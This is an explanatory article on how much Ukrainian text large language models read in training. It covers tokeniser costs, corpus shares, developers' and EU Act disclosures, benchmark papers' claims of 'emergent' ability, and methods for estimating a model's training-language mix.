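# How much text in a language a large language model needs before it works in that language, and how to test languages it was not meant to learn

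## What does it mean for a language to be in a model's training data?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from training data, a very large collection of text that its developers gather mostly from public web pages. Developers usually name some languages that a model supports, but many models also give usable answers in languages their developers never name. The developers may have included text in those languages on purpose or by accident, or the model may be using what it learned from related languages.

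Ukrainian is a useful case for distinguishing these. Close to 40 million people speak it, and the web has tens of billions of words of Ukrainian, yet many model documents do not mention it.

### Pre-training, tokens and tokenisers

Developers build a model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pre-training, in which the model guesses a missing piece of text, usually the next piece. A training program compares the guess with the real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer a little more likely. After trillions of guesses, the developers have a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If it receives a question in Ukrainian, it may well continue with more questions instead of an answer. Most people only use instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further on examples of requests and good replies.

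Later training can hide what a model learned earlier. *mT5* (Xue, Constant and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google model pre-trained on text in 101 languages. After further training on a task with only English examples, the model sometimes gave part of its answer in the wrong language. Mixing some of the original multilingual text into this further training greatly reduced the problem.

Experiments by Xue and colleagues also clearly show cross-lingual transfer, meaning improvement in one language that comes from training on another. They trained mT5 to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, using only English examples, and then tested it in fourteen other languages. Random guessing would score about 33%. The largest version scored 91.6% in English, 85.1% in Russian and 80.3% in Swahili, while the smallest scored 79.6%, 70.1% and 59.7%. The model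 had already been trained on Russian and Swahili text in pre-training, so the results show that skill at a task can transfer between languages, but leave open how much of a language itself a model can learn from other languages.

A model reads and predicts tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts text into tokens, and developers fix its vocabulary before pre-training begins. The common method starts from single characters or bytes, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. As a result, frequent words in languages that are well represented in the sample become single tokens, while words in other languages stay split into several.

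Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, compared how six tokenisers split the same sentences in many languages. English averaged 1.23 tokens per word, Polish 2.25 and Ukrainian 2.66. Ukrainian took 2.16 tokens per word with the tokeniser of Llama 4 Maverick, but 3.62 with that of Qwen3 32B. The Ukrainian word for "responsibility", відповідальність, is four tokens in Gemma 2 and nine in Qwen3. Vocabulary size alone does not determine the count, since Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 both have about 128,000 entries but split that word into four and eight tokens respectively. The number of entries that are pieces of Cyrillic words matters more.

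Ovcharov attributes the gap between Ukrainian and its relatives partly to a shortage of Ukrainian text. The shortage can't explain the whole gap, because Bulgarian, also written in Cyrillic, needs only 2.33 tokens per word and Slovenian 2.28, although the web holds less text in either language than in Ukrainian. Grammar and word length presumably contribute too.

The amount of text in a token depends on the tokenizer. The same Ukrainian text is about 1.7 times as many tokens for Qwen3 as for Llama 4 Maverick, so two developers' token counts are only roughly comparable, even when both are accurate.

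### Share and count

Text has to be labelled by language before it can be counted, and at web scale a small, fast classifier does this, a step called language identification. Common Crawl, the non-profit whose web archive supplies most open training corpora, uses a classifier called CLD2, which distinguishes 160 languages and can report up to three per page. Common Crawl's published percentages count only the main language of each HTML page, so they are shares of pages, not words. Other corpora use other classifiers and cut-offs. For mC4, the corpus behind mT5, Xue and colleagues dropped every page on which the classifier was less than 70% confident. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) used a classifier with 1,880 labels and set a separate cut-off for each language, from 0.3 to 0.9. If a classifier has no label for a language, text in that language is either lost or labelled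 as another language, and closely related languages are easy to confuse.

With labels in place there are two ways to state how much of a language a model has read. Language share is the percentage of the pre-training text in that language. In-language tokens are the absolute number. People quote the first far more often, and on its own it says little:

- 0.1% of 15 trillion tokens is 15 billion tokens.
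- 1% of 300 billion tokens is 3 billion tokens.

The language with a tenth of the share has five times as much text. Real corpora show the same pattern. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) presents a European academic corpus of about 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 languages and compares it with three others, using the same tokeniser for all four. The first two columns below give the paper's figures for Ukrainian, and the last is calculated from the paper's rounded totals.

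| Corpus | Ukrainian tokens | Share of non-English text | Share of all text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPLT 3.0 | 81 billion | 0.60% | 0.28% |
| HPLT 2.0 | 60 billion | 0.84% | 0.54% |
| FineWeb and FineWeb2 | 49 billion | 1.02% | 0.22% |
| MADLAD-400 | 31 billion | 1.17% | 0.70% |

HPLT 3.0 has the most Ukrainian text and MADLAD-400 the least. The order is exactly reversed for Ukrainian's share of the non-English text, because the corpora with more Ukrainian also have more text in other languages. Ukrainian is 1.02% of FineWeb without English and 0.22% with it (last column), so a percentage is close to useless unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of.

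A corpus is also not yet a training run. Developers of multilingual models often read small languages more than once and large ones only in part. Xue and colleagues drew text from each language *L* with probability

p(L) ∝ |L|^α, with α = 0.3,

where |L| is the number of examples in that language. With α = 1 the training mix would copy the corpus, and with α = 0 every language would get an equal part. mC4 has 756 million Russian pages and 39 million Ukrainian ones, a ratio of about 19 to 1. Raised to the power 0.3, that becomes 2.4 to 1. Ukrainian thus rose from 0.65% of the corpus to about 1.5% of the mix. Since the whole run came to roughly a trillion tokens, mT5 read about 15 billion tokens of Ukrainian, out of 41 billion on hand.

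The corpus held 0.3 billion tokens of Amharic, an Ethiopian language, but the same rule gave Amharic 0.29% of the training mix, or nearly 3 billion tokens, so the model went over the same text about ten times. Repeating text is less useful than adding the same amount of new text, and Xue and colleagues warn that a model may overfit if developers sample a small language too often. A figure for in-language tokens is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of them were distinct.

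### How much Ukrainian there is

FineWeb2 has 25.6 billion words of Ukrainian in 53 million documents, which Penedo and colleagues extracted from 96 Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2013 and April 2024. Ukrainian is the seventeenth largest of the corpus's 1,868 combinations of language and script by size on disk (English has a separate corpus). HPLT 3.0, which includes crawls up to 2025, has the 81 billion tokens given above. W3Techs' *Usage of Ukrainian as content language broken down by client-side programming languages* (2026) lists Ukrainian as the language of 0.7% of websites with a known language in July 2026.

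The table below compares it with Russian, Polish and Amharic. The rows for OSCAR and CulturaX, two other open web corpora, come from Ovcharov. The rows for mC4 and FineWeb2 come from the teams that built those corpora.

| Corpus and unit | Ukrainian | Polish | Russian | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mC4, billion tokens | 41 | 130 | 713 | 0.3 |
| OSCAR 23.01, billion words | 3.2 | 18.1 | 78.0 | – |
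| CulturaX, billion tokens | 38.2 | 117.3 | 737.2 | – |
| FineWeb2, billion words | 25.6 | 73.1 | 588.6 | 0.24 |

Russian has 17 to 24 times as much text as Ukrainian. Polish, which has about as many speakers as Ukrainian, has about three times as much text in three of the corpora and nearly six times as much in OSCAR. Amharic has tens of millions of speakers but less than a hundredth as much text as Ukrainian. The ratios are safer to rely on than the absolute numbers, which vary between corpora because each team cleans web text differently and counts in its own unit.

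*UA-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026), a test of legal reasoning in Ukrainian, puts the language at 0.5% of mC4, with 18 times less text than Russian and 2.4 times less than Polish. The 0.5% figure needs correction. It is cited to Ovcharov's tokeniser paper, which lists 196 gigabytes of Ukrainian, 473 of Polish and 3,615 of Russian. Those sizes match both ratios, but the tokeniser paper gives no percentage and no source for its mC4 figures.

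Xue and colleagues, who built mC4, originally counted 41 billion Ukrainian tokens out of 6.3 trillion, or 0.65%, with 17 times as much Russian and 3.2 times as much Polish. The quoted Russian ratio agrees with these counts, but the quoted 0.5% is somewhat low and has no apparent source, and the quoted Polish ratio is about a quarter too low.

The Polish discrepancy probably comes from measuring in gigabytes. A Cyrillic letter takes two bytes in the standard encoding and most Polish letters take one, so gigabytes overstate the amount of Ukrainian relative to Polish. FineWeb2 has 1.7 times as much Polish as Ukrainian in gigabytes, but 2.9 times as much in words. For Russian, which also uses Cyrillic, the ratio to Ukrainian is 23 on either measure. The better mC4 figure to cite for Ukrainian is 0.65% of tokens, though it describes a corpus from 2020. Even when Google trained mT5 on that corpus,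 Ukrainian made up more than twice that share of the training text.

### What "low-resource" means, and why the label misleads

Researchers often call a language like Ukrainian low-resource. The term can mean that the language has too little digital text for pre-training, or that it has too few labelled datasets, which are collections of examples with correct answers used to train models for a task or to test them.

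The best-known scale combines labelled data and unlabelled text. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi and colleagues, 2020) sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes, from 0 (almost nothing of either kind) to 5 (plenty of both). It measures labelled data by the entries in two dataset catalogues and unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia articles. Ukrainian is in class 3, for languages with a solid presence on the web but too few labelled datasets.

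Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is also in class 3. It has an enormous Wikipedia, mostly written by a bot. mC4 contains 0.2 billion tokens of Cebuano and 41 billion of Ukrainian, about 200 times as many, though both languages are in the same class. The classes are therefore a poor guide to how much text a model can have read in a language, and a better guide to how much attention researchers had paid to it by 2020.

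Other authors use the same terms to describe only the amount of text. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *DCAD-2000*, call a language high-resource above 100 million, medium from 1 million, low from 100,000 and very low below that, but they don't give the unit. If they mean documents, as their tallies for FineWeb2 suggest, Ukrainian is a medium-resource language and Polish a high-resource one. A language can also change class when someone publishes a larger crawl.

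A shortage of tests doesn't always accompany a shortage of text. Oepen and colleagues on the HPLT team needed tests in nine European languages to compare training corpora. They could use an existing multi-task benchmark for Basque, which had 3.2 billion tokens, but had to assemble one from seven separate datasets for Ukrainian, which had 25 times as much text. Ukrainian is short of tests, but it is short of text only compared with much larger languages.

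When a language has very little text available, that text can also lack variety. Penedo and colleagues found that in 70% of their 1,868 language and script combinations, more than half of the documents came from Bible or Wikipedia sites. A model trained only on scripture in a language does have that language in its training data, but not the range of text most of its speakers would want.

### Listed, incidental and absent

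For a given model, a language falls into one of three categories. It is **listed** if the developer states in its documents that the model was trained on it or supports it. It is present only as **incidental data** if the developer included its text unintentionally. It is **absent** if the data contain no text in it, or so little that nobody can find any.

The grades do not measure how much text there is. Yoruba is a listed language of mT5 with only 0.05 billion tokens. Incidental data can easily exceed that, because language filters usually classify whole pages. The English FineWeb corpus includes a page if the classifier is at least 65% confident that the page is English, and such a page may still contain a quotation, a comment thread or half an interview in Ukrainian. Oepen and colleagues found that, on average, only about 71.5% of the segments in an HPLT 3.0 document were in its labelled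 language, although some of that gap will be due to classifier errors. If one token in ten thousand of a 15-trillion-token "English" corpus were stray Ukrainian, the model would be trained on 1.5 billion tokens of Ukrainian, slightly more than all the Basque in mC4.

A language is **unlisted** if the documents leave it out. It may be absent from the training data, incidental, or included on purpose. For example, a developer who trains on all of FineWeb2 has chosen to include 25.6 billion words of Ukrainian, but can still leave Ukrainian off a published list of ten supported languages, perhaps because nobody tested the model in languages outside the list or because the company does not want to promise support for them.

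Which of these is likely depends on the language. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but FineWeb2 has over a hundred documents for only 1,226 combinations of language and script, so for most languages absence is a reasonable first guess. Ukrainian is probably present, because keeping it out of a web-scale collection takes deliberate and strict filtering. For example, the filter for C4, an older English corpus, discarded every page that a classifier rated less than 99% likely to be English.

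## What do developers report about languages, and how are those reports read?

Developers describe a model's languages in technical reports, in model cards (short pages that accompany a model and describe its uses and limits) and in the training-data summaries that European Union law has required since 2025. Some developers give the exact amount of text in each language, while others give no figures. Ukrainian can be missing from these documents for different reasons.

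### From a full breakdown to silence

BLOOM, an open model released in 2022 by an international group of researchers called BigScience, is a good example of full disclosure. BigScience published the amount of training text in each of the model's 46 human languages, from 30% of the total for English down to about 0.00002% for Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia. Since the whole corpus was about 1.6 terabytes, the Chitumbuka text was well under a megabyte, which is less than a long novel. BLOOM is therefore unlikely to write Chitumbuka well, even though it is one of the model's listed languages.

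A language's absence from a full breakdown is also informative. BLOOM's breakdown lists no Slavic languages, so BigScience evidently did not set out to train the model on Ukrainian, and any Ukrainian in the corpus is incidental data. The breakdown for TildeOpen, a 2025 model from the Latvian company Tilde, covers 34 languages, including Ukrainian.

Meta's statements about its Llama models became less detailed while the training data grew. In early 2023, Meta named the twenty languages, including Ukrainian, in which it had used Wikipedia to train the first Llama. Its Llama 2 paper, published later that year, gives language shares for the training data, including 89.7% English, 0.13% Russian, 0.09% Polish and 0.07% Ukrainian. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so if the percentages are of tokens, about 1.4 billion of them were Ukrainian. Meta still recommended the model only for use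 in English.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens but published no such table for it. In the model card, Meta lists eight supported languages (English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai) and notes that the training data also covered others. Ukrainian is therefore no longer listed, but Meta gave no indication that it had removed Ukrainian from the data.

Meta reported in 2025 that Llama 4 was pre-trained on 200 languages, more than 100 of them with over a billion tokens each. A count that large is nearly as strong evidence that Ukrainian was included as naming it would be, because Ukrainian ranks so high in web corpora that a developer could hardly reach a hundred languages of that size without it. A count of 30 would leave more doubt, because developers also choose languages by market. For a language with very little text, even a count of 200 doesn't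 show whether it was included.

Some developers do not report which languages their models were trained on. The technical report that the French company Mistral published with Mistral 7B in 2023 covers the model's design and test scores but not its training data, and does not name even English as a training language.

### How common each kind of disclosure is

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. Fifteen were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the model, and eight were closed. The paper scores each release on five yes-or-no questions, with one point for every yes.

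| Did the developer... | Open-weight (of 15) | Closed (of 8) | All (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| disclose the language composition of the training data? | 9 | 0 | 9 (39%) |
| report any multilingual test? | – | – | 15 (65%) |
| list the languages it tested? | 11 | 1 | 12 (52%) |
| name a technique for detecting test contamination? | – | – | 4 (17%) |
| report the results of a contamination check? | 3 | 0 | 3 (13%) |

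Most of these counts follow directly from the paper's percentages. The 4 in the fourth row comes from the average score. The 23 releases averaged 1.87 points, which gives a total of 43, and the other rows account for 39 of those points. Open-weight releases averaged 2.47 points out of 5, and closed ones averaged 0.75.

The top row matters most, as it shows that no developer of a closed model disclosed which languages it had trained on. The nine open-weight releases that passed may still differ a good deal in how much they disclose, because on a yes-or-no question a plain list of languages can earn the same point as a table of token counts.

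The bottom row probably overstates how much developers report about test contamination, which is the presence of test items, or translations of them, in the training data. For Google's Gemma, Uppadhyay and colleagues count "quality reweighting", which changes how often a model sees different texts in training. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, they count TroubleshootingBench, a test about laboratory protocols in biology. Neither detects test items in training data.

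Even the releases with multilingual results are hard to compare, because the three most popular multilingual tests each appear in the documents of only four releases. Written descriptions don't help much either. The developers of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, called it "very English centric", but we can't tell from that how much Ukrainian text it was trained on.

The sample is small, at 23 releases, and one closed model more or less would change the closed column by 12 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced some of those in the sample, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and developers can change what they report between releases, as Meta did.

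Average scores also fell on a broader measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the index, which rates large developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about data, computing power, risks and use. The average dropped from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the 2025 edition used revised questions and added several companies. Languages are a very small part of the index, so it is evidence about disclosure in general and not about any one model's languages.

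### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market, including providers of open models, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. One field is for a description of the languages in the training data, "focusing in particular on EU official languages". Ukrainian is not one of the 24 official languages. A provider could therefore list the EU languages, add "and many others", and fairly claim to have filled in the field, however much Ukrainian was in the training data.

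The template does not ask for amounts by language. The provider ticks one of three boxes for all text combined: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The middle box spans a factor of 10,000. According to the notice, providers need not disclose the exact mix of their data, which the European Commission justifies as protecting trade secrets. A fully compliant summary can therefore omit a language's share of the data and its number of tokens.

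The summary also combines all stages of training, so a language might appear in it only because the developer used a few thousand instructions in that language after pre-training. When a company modifies another company's model, its summary only has to cover the data it added. So the summary for Bielik, a Polish model built on one of Mistral's, can't show which languages the Mistral model learned in pre-training.

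Two other fields could be more useful for Ukrainian than the one about languages:

- **Public datasets.** Providers must name every public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data they used for text. If one of them is FineWeb2, anyone can look up how much Ukrainian it contains, though the provider may have used only part of it.
- **Websites.** Providers must list the domains from which they collected the most content, normally the top 10%. Sites ending in .ua on such a list would be good evidence of text from Ukraine, although some of it would be in Russian.

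The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a missing summary is not always a breach. The EU's AI Office could enforce the rules only from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What the published summaries contain

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026. They first checked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. A wider search found four, for Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, the Swiss Apertus models, Bielik, and Bria 3.2. They also assessed a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft had not labelled as a summary under the Act.

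They scored the documents on 242 questions, with full, half or no credit for each and more weight for the important ones. On transparency, Apertus scored 93%, Bielik 88%, Bria 87%, SmolLM3 83% and Phi-4 33%. Small and open developers had shown that a good summary was possible before any of the six large companies published one.

Five of Blankvoort and colleagues' 242 questions concern the template's field on languages. They ask whether the summary describes the languages, whether it lists them instead of only counting them, whether it mentions the EU languages, whether the description is accurate, and whether it is free of irrelevant material. None of the five asks how much text there was. Outsiders would struggle to judge accuracy for a model whose data are not public. The published scores are for whole sections of the template, and languages share a section with contact details, dates and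 data sizes. The five documents scored between 70% and 87% on transparency in that section, but these scores don't show how each did on languages.

Bielik's summary, for example, goes further than the template requires. Its developers use an optional comments field to mention Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two small languages of Poland that, like Ukrainian, are not official EU languages. Other developers could mention Ukrainian in the same field.

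Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. Maynard's mid-2026 blog post, *eu ai act training transparency*, still listed Anthropic, Mistral and xAI among the companies that had not used the template. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* discussed summaries from Anthropic and Mistral, so both had evidently published by then. The lab, where two of the January study's authors work, later raised its count to 80 summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency* but still criticised vague and incomplete answers.

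For Ukrainian, the quality of the answers matters more than their number. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Without those names, readers can't check whether any Ukrainian sites were included.

Enforcement may lead developers to report more, but probably not about languages first. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. A Californian law on training data has so far produced little additional detail. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute*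 (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and general.

### From "not listed" to "a new language"

*EMOBENCH-UA* (Dementieva, Babakov and Fraser, 2025) presents a set of 4,949 Ukrainian tweets labelled by emotion. *CROSSNEWS-UA* (Dementieva, Sukhodolskaya and Fraser, 2025) presents 500 pairs of news articles for testing how well a model judges the similarity of two reports. Both papers introduce the language models they tested with nearly the same sentence, which notes that reports on pre-training data do not always mention Ukrainian explicitly and credits the "emerging abilities" of large models with promising results in "new languages", citing a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues.

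Written out in full, the reasoning would be:

1. The developer's documents do not list Ukrainian.
2. Ukrainian is therefore new to the model, which did not train on it.
3. The model still gives useful results in Ukrainian.
4. The ability therefore emerged, in the sense that Wei and colleagues gave the word.

Neither paper states step 2 outright. Readers will naturally take the sentence to mean that Ukrainian was missing from the training data, and its explanation by emergence works only if that is true. "New languages" could also loosely mean languages that nobody had yet tested.

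Step 2 does not follow from step 1, and it is probably false for the models in these papers. Both papers tested Llama 3 models. Meta had already published the share of Ukrainian in Llama 2's training data, and its card for Llama 3.1, the version tested in CrossNews-UA, states that the training data included languages beyond the supported ones. Both papers also tested Mistral 7B. Mistral's report named no training languages, so the same reasoning would imply that English was a new language for that model.

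EmoBench-UA adds three models under the DeepSeek name. DeepSeek made two of them by further training existing Qwen and Llama models. The pre-training languages of these two are those of the original models, so a reader would look for them in the Qwen and Llama documentation rather than in DeepSeek's model card.

Bayes' rule shows how much silence should count. Take the odds that Ukrainian is present in the training data, as they stood before anyone read the documents, and update them:

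odds after reading = odds before × P(unlisted | present) / P(unlisted | absent)

If developers never disclose their languages, a language goes unmentioned whether or not it was in the training data, so the omission does not change the odds. This is roughly true of the eight closed models in the audit. A short list of supported languages changes the odds only a little. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 that a web-trained model read some Ukrainian. Suppose also that a developer with Ukrainian in the data would leave it off such a list 80% of the time, and a developer without it always would. If Ukrainian is missing from the list, the odds fall to 9 × 0.8, or 7.2 to 1, and the probability falls from 90% to 88%. These inputs are illustrative, but the probability stays high for any plausible values. An omission is strong evidence only when the developer publishes a full breakdown like BLOOM's, and even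 then it is evidence only that the developer did not include text in that language on purpose.

### What Wei and colleagues claimed

The citation does not support step 4 either. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collects tasks on which models scored about as well as random guessing up to a certain size and clearly better beyond it. The tasks include arithmetic, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian.

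The Persian example is the closest to the Ukrainian case. It shows that a larger model may succeed in a language where a smaller one fails. But it compares models of different sizes, not models trained with and without Persian, so it gives no reason to think that Persian was absent from the training data. An ability that is emergent in this sense can still depend entirely on text in the model's training data.

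*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the sudden jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, steady progress on single digits looks like a sudden jump.

To show that the ability to handle Ukrainian emerged in Wei and colleagues' sense, researchers would need to test models of increasing size trained on the same data and find that the small ones scored near chance. Showing that a model could handle Ukrainian without having read any would require knowing that its training data contained none. Neither benchmark paper was meant to show either of these things, and their datasets and scores don't depend on the explanation for the models' ability in Ukrainian.

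### What the benchmark papers got right

Both papers open by observing that Ukrainian is often missing from developers' reports. This is accurate and careful, since it describes the reports rather than the training data. The papers also describe what each developer's documentation offers, including encouragement from Meta and DeepSeek to try their models in other languages. Many other papers only list the models they tested.

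Both papers also include models whose developers list Ukrainian. EmoBench-UA tests EuroLLM, a European project that covers Ukrainian by design, and CrossNews-UA tests Aya-23, a multilingual model from the Canadian company Cohere. Both test older, smaller models too, such as multilingual BERT, which Dementieva and colleagues chose because its training data contained Ukrainian. Readers can therefore use the same texts to compare models whose developers list Ukrainian with models whose developers do not.

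The comparison does not support the idea that models work better in the languages their developers list, but it is a weak test. In EmoBench-UA, the EuroLLM model scored lower than Mistral 7B, but it is only about a quarter of the size. The comparison in CrossNews-UA is fairer because Llama 3.1 and Aya-23 both have 8 billion parameters. Llama averaged 0.42 and Aya 0.29 over the four questions about each news pair, where 1 is a perfect score. Dementieva and colleagues called Llama's lead unexpected.

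However, Aya's scores look odd because they equal Mistral 7B's to two decimal places on three of the four questions. Either the two models gave very similar answers, perhaps by choosing the same label for most pairs, or the table contains a copying error. If Aya mostly repeated one label, its low score may reflect how it handled the instructions more than its ability in Ukrainian. If Llama really was better, it may have been trained on more Ukrainian text than Aya, since a developer can list a language but train on little of it.

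## How can an outsider estimate which languages a model was trained on?

When a developer doesn't publish a breakdown of the training data by language, an outsider can search the training corpus (if it is public), study the tokeniser, look at what the model writes without a prompt, ask the model which languages it was trained on, or measure how well it predicts text in a language. These methods need different kinds of access and are prone to different errors.

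### Searching a published corpus

A few developers, including those of the OLMo and LLM-jp models, publish their training text, so anyone can run language identification over it and count the documents labelled Ukrainian. This is the most direct method and the only one that can trace incidental data to particular pages, but most developers keep their corpora private.

The main difficulty in measuring how much Ukrainian a corpus contains is telling it apart from Russian. The languages share most of their alphabet and many words (книга means "book" in both), so a classifier can easily mislabel a headline or a short comment. Even a low error rate matters, because a corpus like FineWeb2 has 23 times as much Russian as Ukrainian. If a classifier labelled 1% of the Russian text as Ukrainian, the Ukrainian count would rise by 23%, while labelling 1% of the Ukrainian text as Russian would lower it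 by only 1%.

The letters on a page are an easy second check. Ukrainian uses ї, є and ґ, which modern Russian lacks, while Russian uses ы, э, ъ and ё. A page with many ї's and no ы's is almost certainly Ukrainian. The letter і is weaker evidence because Belarusian uses it too.

In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested GlotLID, a classifier built for low-resource languages, on ten samples in each of 201 languages. It gave exactly the right code for 81.4% of the samples and no decision for 9.1%. Some of the errors were only disagreements about dialect or script. An average over 201 languages doesn't show how often a classifier confuses Ukrainian with Russian, so an auditor should test that pair on texts whose language is known.

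Developers' own figures depend on the same tools. *MEXA* (2024), a paper about testing English-centric models, notes that Meta calculated Llama 2's language shares with the fastText classifier, using a confidence cut-off of 0.5. Meta put 8.38% of the data under "unknown", part of which is program code. Meta's table includes only languages that make up more than 0.005% of the data. In a run of 2 trillion tokens, a language could have almost 100 million tokens and still be missing from the table.

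The text a model is trained on can also differ from the corpus. Training programs pack documents into windows of equal length, and some discard the text that doesn't fit. In the experiments of *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), packing discarded between 30% and 44% of the text, and some languages lost more than others. Depending on the tokeniser, the share of Chinese was up to 38% above the planned figure, and the share of Tamil up to 41% below it.

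### Reading the tokeniser

Developers often publish a closed model's tokeniser because customers need it to estimate their costs. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a tokeniser can reveal the mix of languages in the text used to build it.

The common type of tokeniser stores an ordered list of merge rules, each of which joins the pair of tokens that was most frequent at that step in training. If the first rule joins "t" and "h", no other pair was more common in the text the tokeniser was trained on.

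Suppose someone built a tokeniser from English and Ukrainian text in unknown proportions, and α is the share of English. We count letter pairs in our own samples of each language, and find these rates per 1,000 pairs (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | English | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| th | 30 | 0 |
| in | 20 | 0 |
| на | 0 | 20 |

The first merge in the tokeniser is "th", so "th" was at least as common in the mix as "на". This gives 30α ≥ 20(1 − α), so α is at least 0.4. The second merge is "на", so "на" was at least as common as "in". This gives 20(1 − α) ≥ 20α, so α is at most 0.5. These two merges are enough to show that English made up between 40% and 50% of the text.

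A real tokeniser has tens of thousands of merges, and each one gives an inequality for every pair that it beat:

Σ αᵢ cᵢ(merged pair) ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ(other pair)

Here αᵢ is the share of language *i*, and cᵢ is how often the pair occurs in a sample of that language after all the earlier merges. The samples are never identical to the original text, so some inequalities will conflict. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow violations and look for the shares that minimize the total violation. This is a linear program, which existing software can solve. They used up to the first 30,000 merges, and the hardest cases took about a day.

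The method was tested on 100 tokenisers built from random mixes of 112 languages. Its estimates of each language's share were typically off by about 0.014 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for random guessing, when the average share was 0.9%. These errors are converted from the average base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error, which was −7.69 for the method and −3.82 for guessing.

That test favoured the method because the samples came from the same web corpus as the tokenisers' training text. When Hayase and colleagues used samples from Wikipedia instead, in a test with ten languages, the typical error grew from about 0.015 to 1.7 percentage points. With an error that large, the method could not reliably detect a language that made up 1% of the text. The method also did worse on tokenisers that start from characters instead of bytes, such as those of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

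They then applied the method to commercial tokenisers. These are some of their estimates:

| Tokeniser | Ukrainian | Polish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (also used for GPT-4) | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| First Llama (also used for Llama 2) | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3, added merges only | 2.7% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemma | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

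Llama 2 provides a rare check on whether such figures also describe pre-training data. The tokeniser estimate for Ukrainian is almost 19 times the 0.07% that Meta published. The estimate for Chinese is 0.0%, but Meta's figures, reproduced in *All Languages Matter* (2023), put Chinese at 0.13% of the pre-training data, or roughly 2.6 billion tokens. Part of the Chinese error may come from the method, which tends to underestimate languages with many characters when a tokeniser starts from characters.

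Llama 3 shows the same gap on a larger scale. Meta copied the 100,000 merges of GPT-3.5's tokeniser and added 27,744 more. Hayase and colleagues estimate that 48.5% of the text used to learn the added merges was in languages other than English. But Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that only about 8% of the pre-training tokens were multilingual text. Both figures can be right, because Meta added the merges largely to handle more languages and so had good reason to learn them from text with far less English than the pre-training data.

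The individual merges can be informative too. The first 50 that Meta added include those that form the letters ї and є and the pairs ід, ів and ці, all common in Ukrainian. GPT-3.5's tokeniser had no token for ї and split the letter in two. ї would probably not rank so high unless Meta had deliberately included a good deal of Ukrainian.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, propose a newer method that uses the position of each token in the vocabulary. Earlier tokens are generally more frequent, and the relation between position and frequency looks similar across languages. They measure this relation on known text, use it to estimate the frequency of every token in the hidden text, and then add up these estimates by language. On an equal mix of English, French, Japanese and Chinese, their average error was about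 3% of a language's share, compared with 9% for the older method.

Four large languages with equal shares of the training data are an easy case. Ukrainian would be harder because it has many tokens in common with Russian and usually makes up a much smaller share. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, point out that outsiders can't check such estimates for ChatGPT, Qwen or DeepSeek while their training data remain private.

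### Sampling text from the model

A base model that generates text without a prompt should produce languages in roughly the proportions in which they appeared in its training data. Takase and Honda (2026) used this idea in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* to estimate the share of each language in the training data of several open-weight models. They had each model generate 100,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens, starting from only the beginning-of-text token, and used fastText to identify the language of each sequence.

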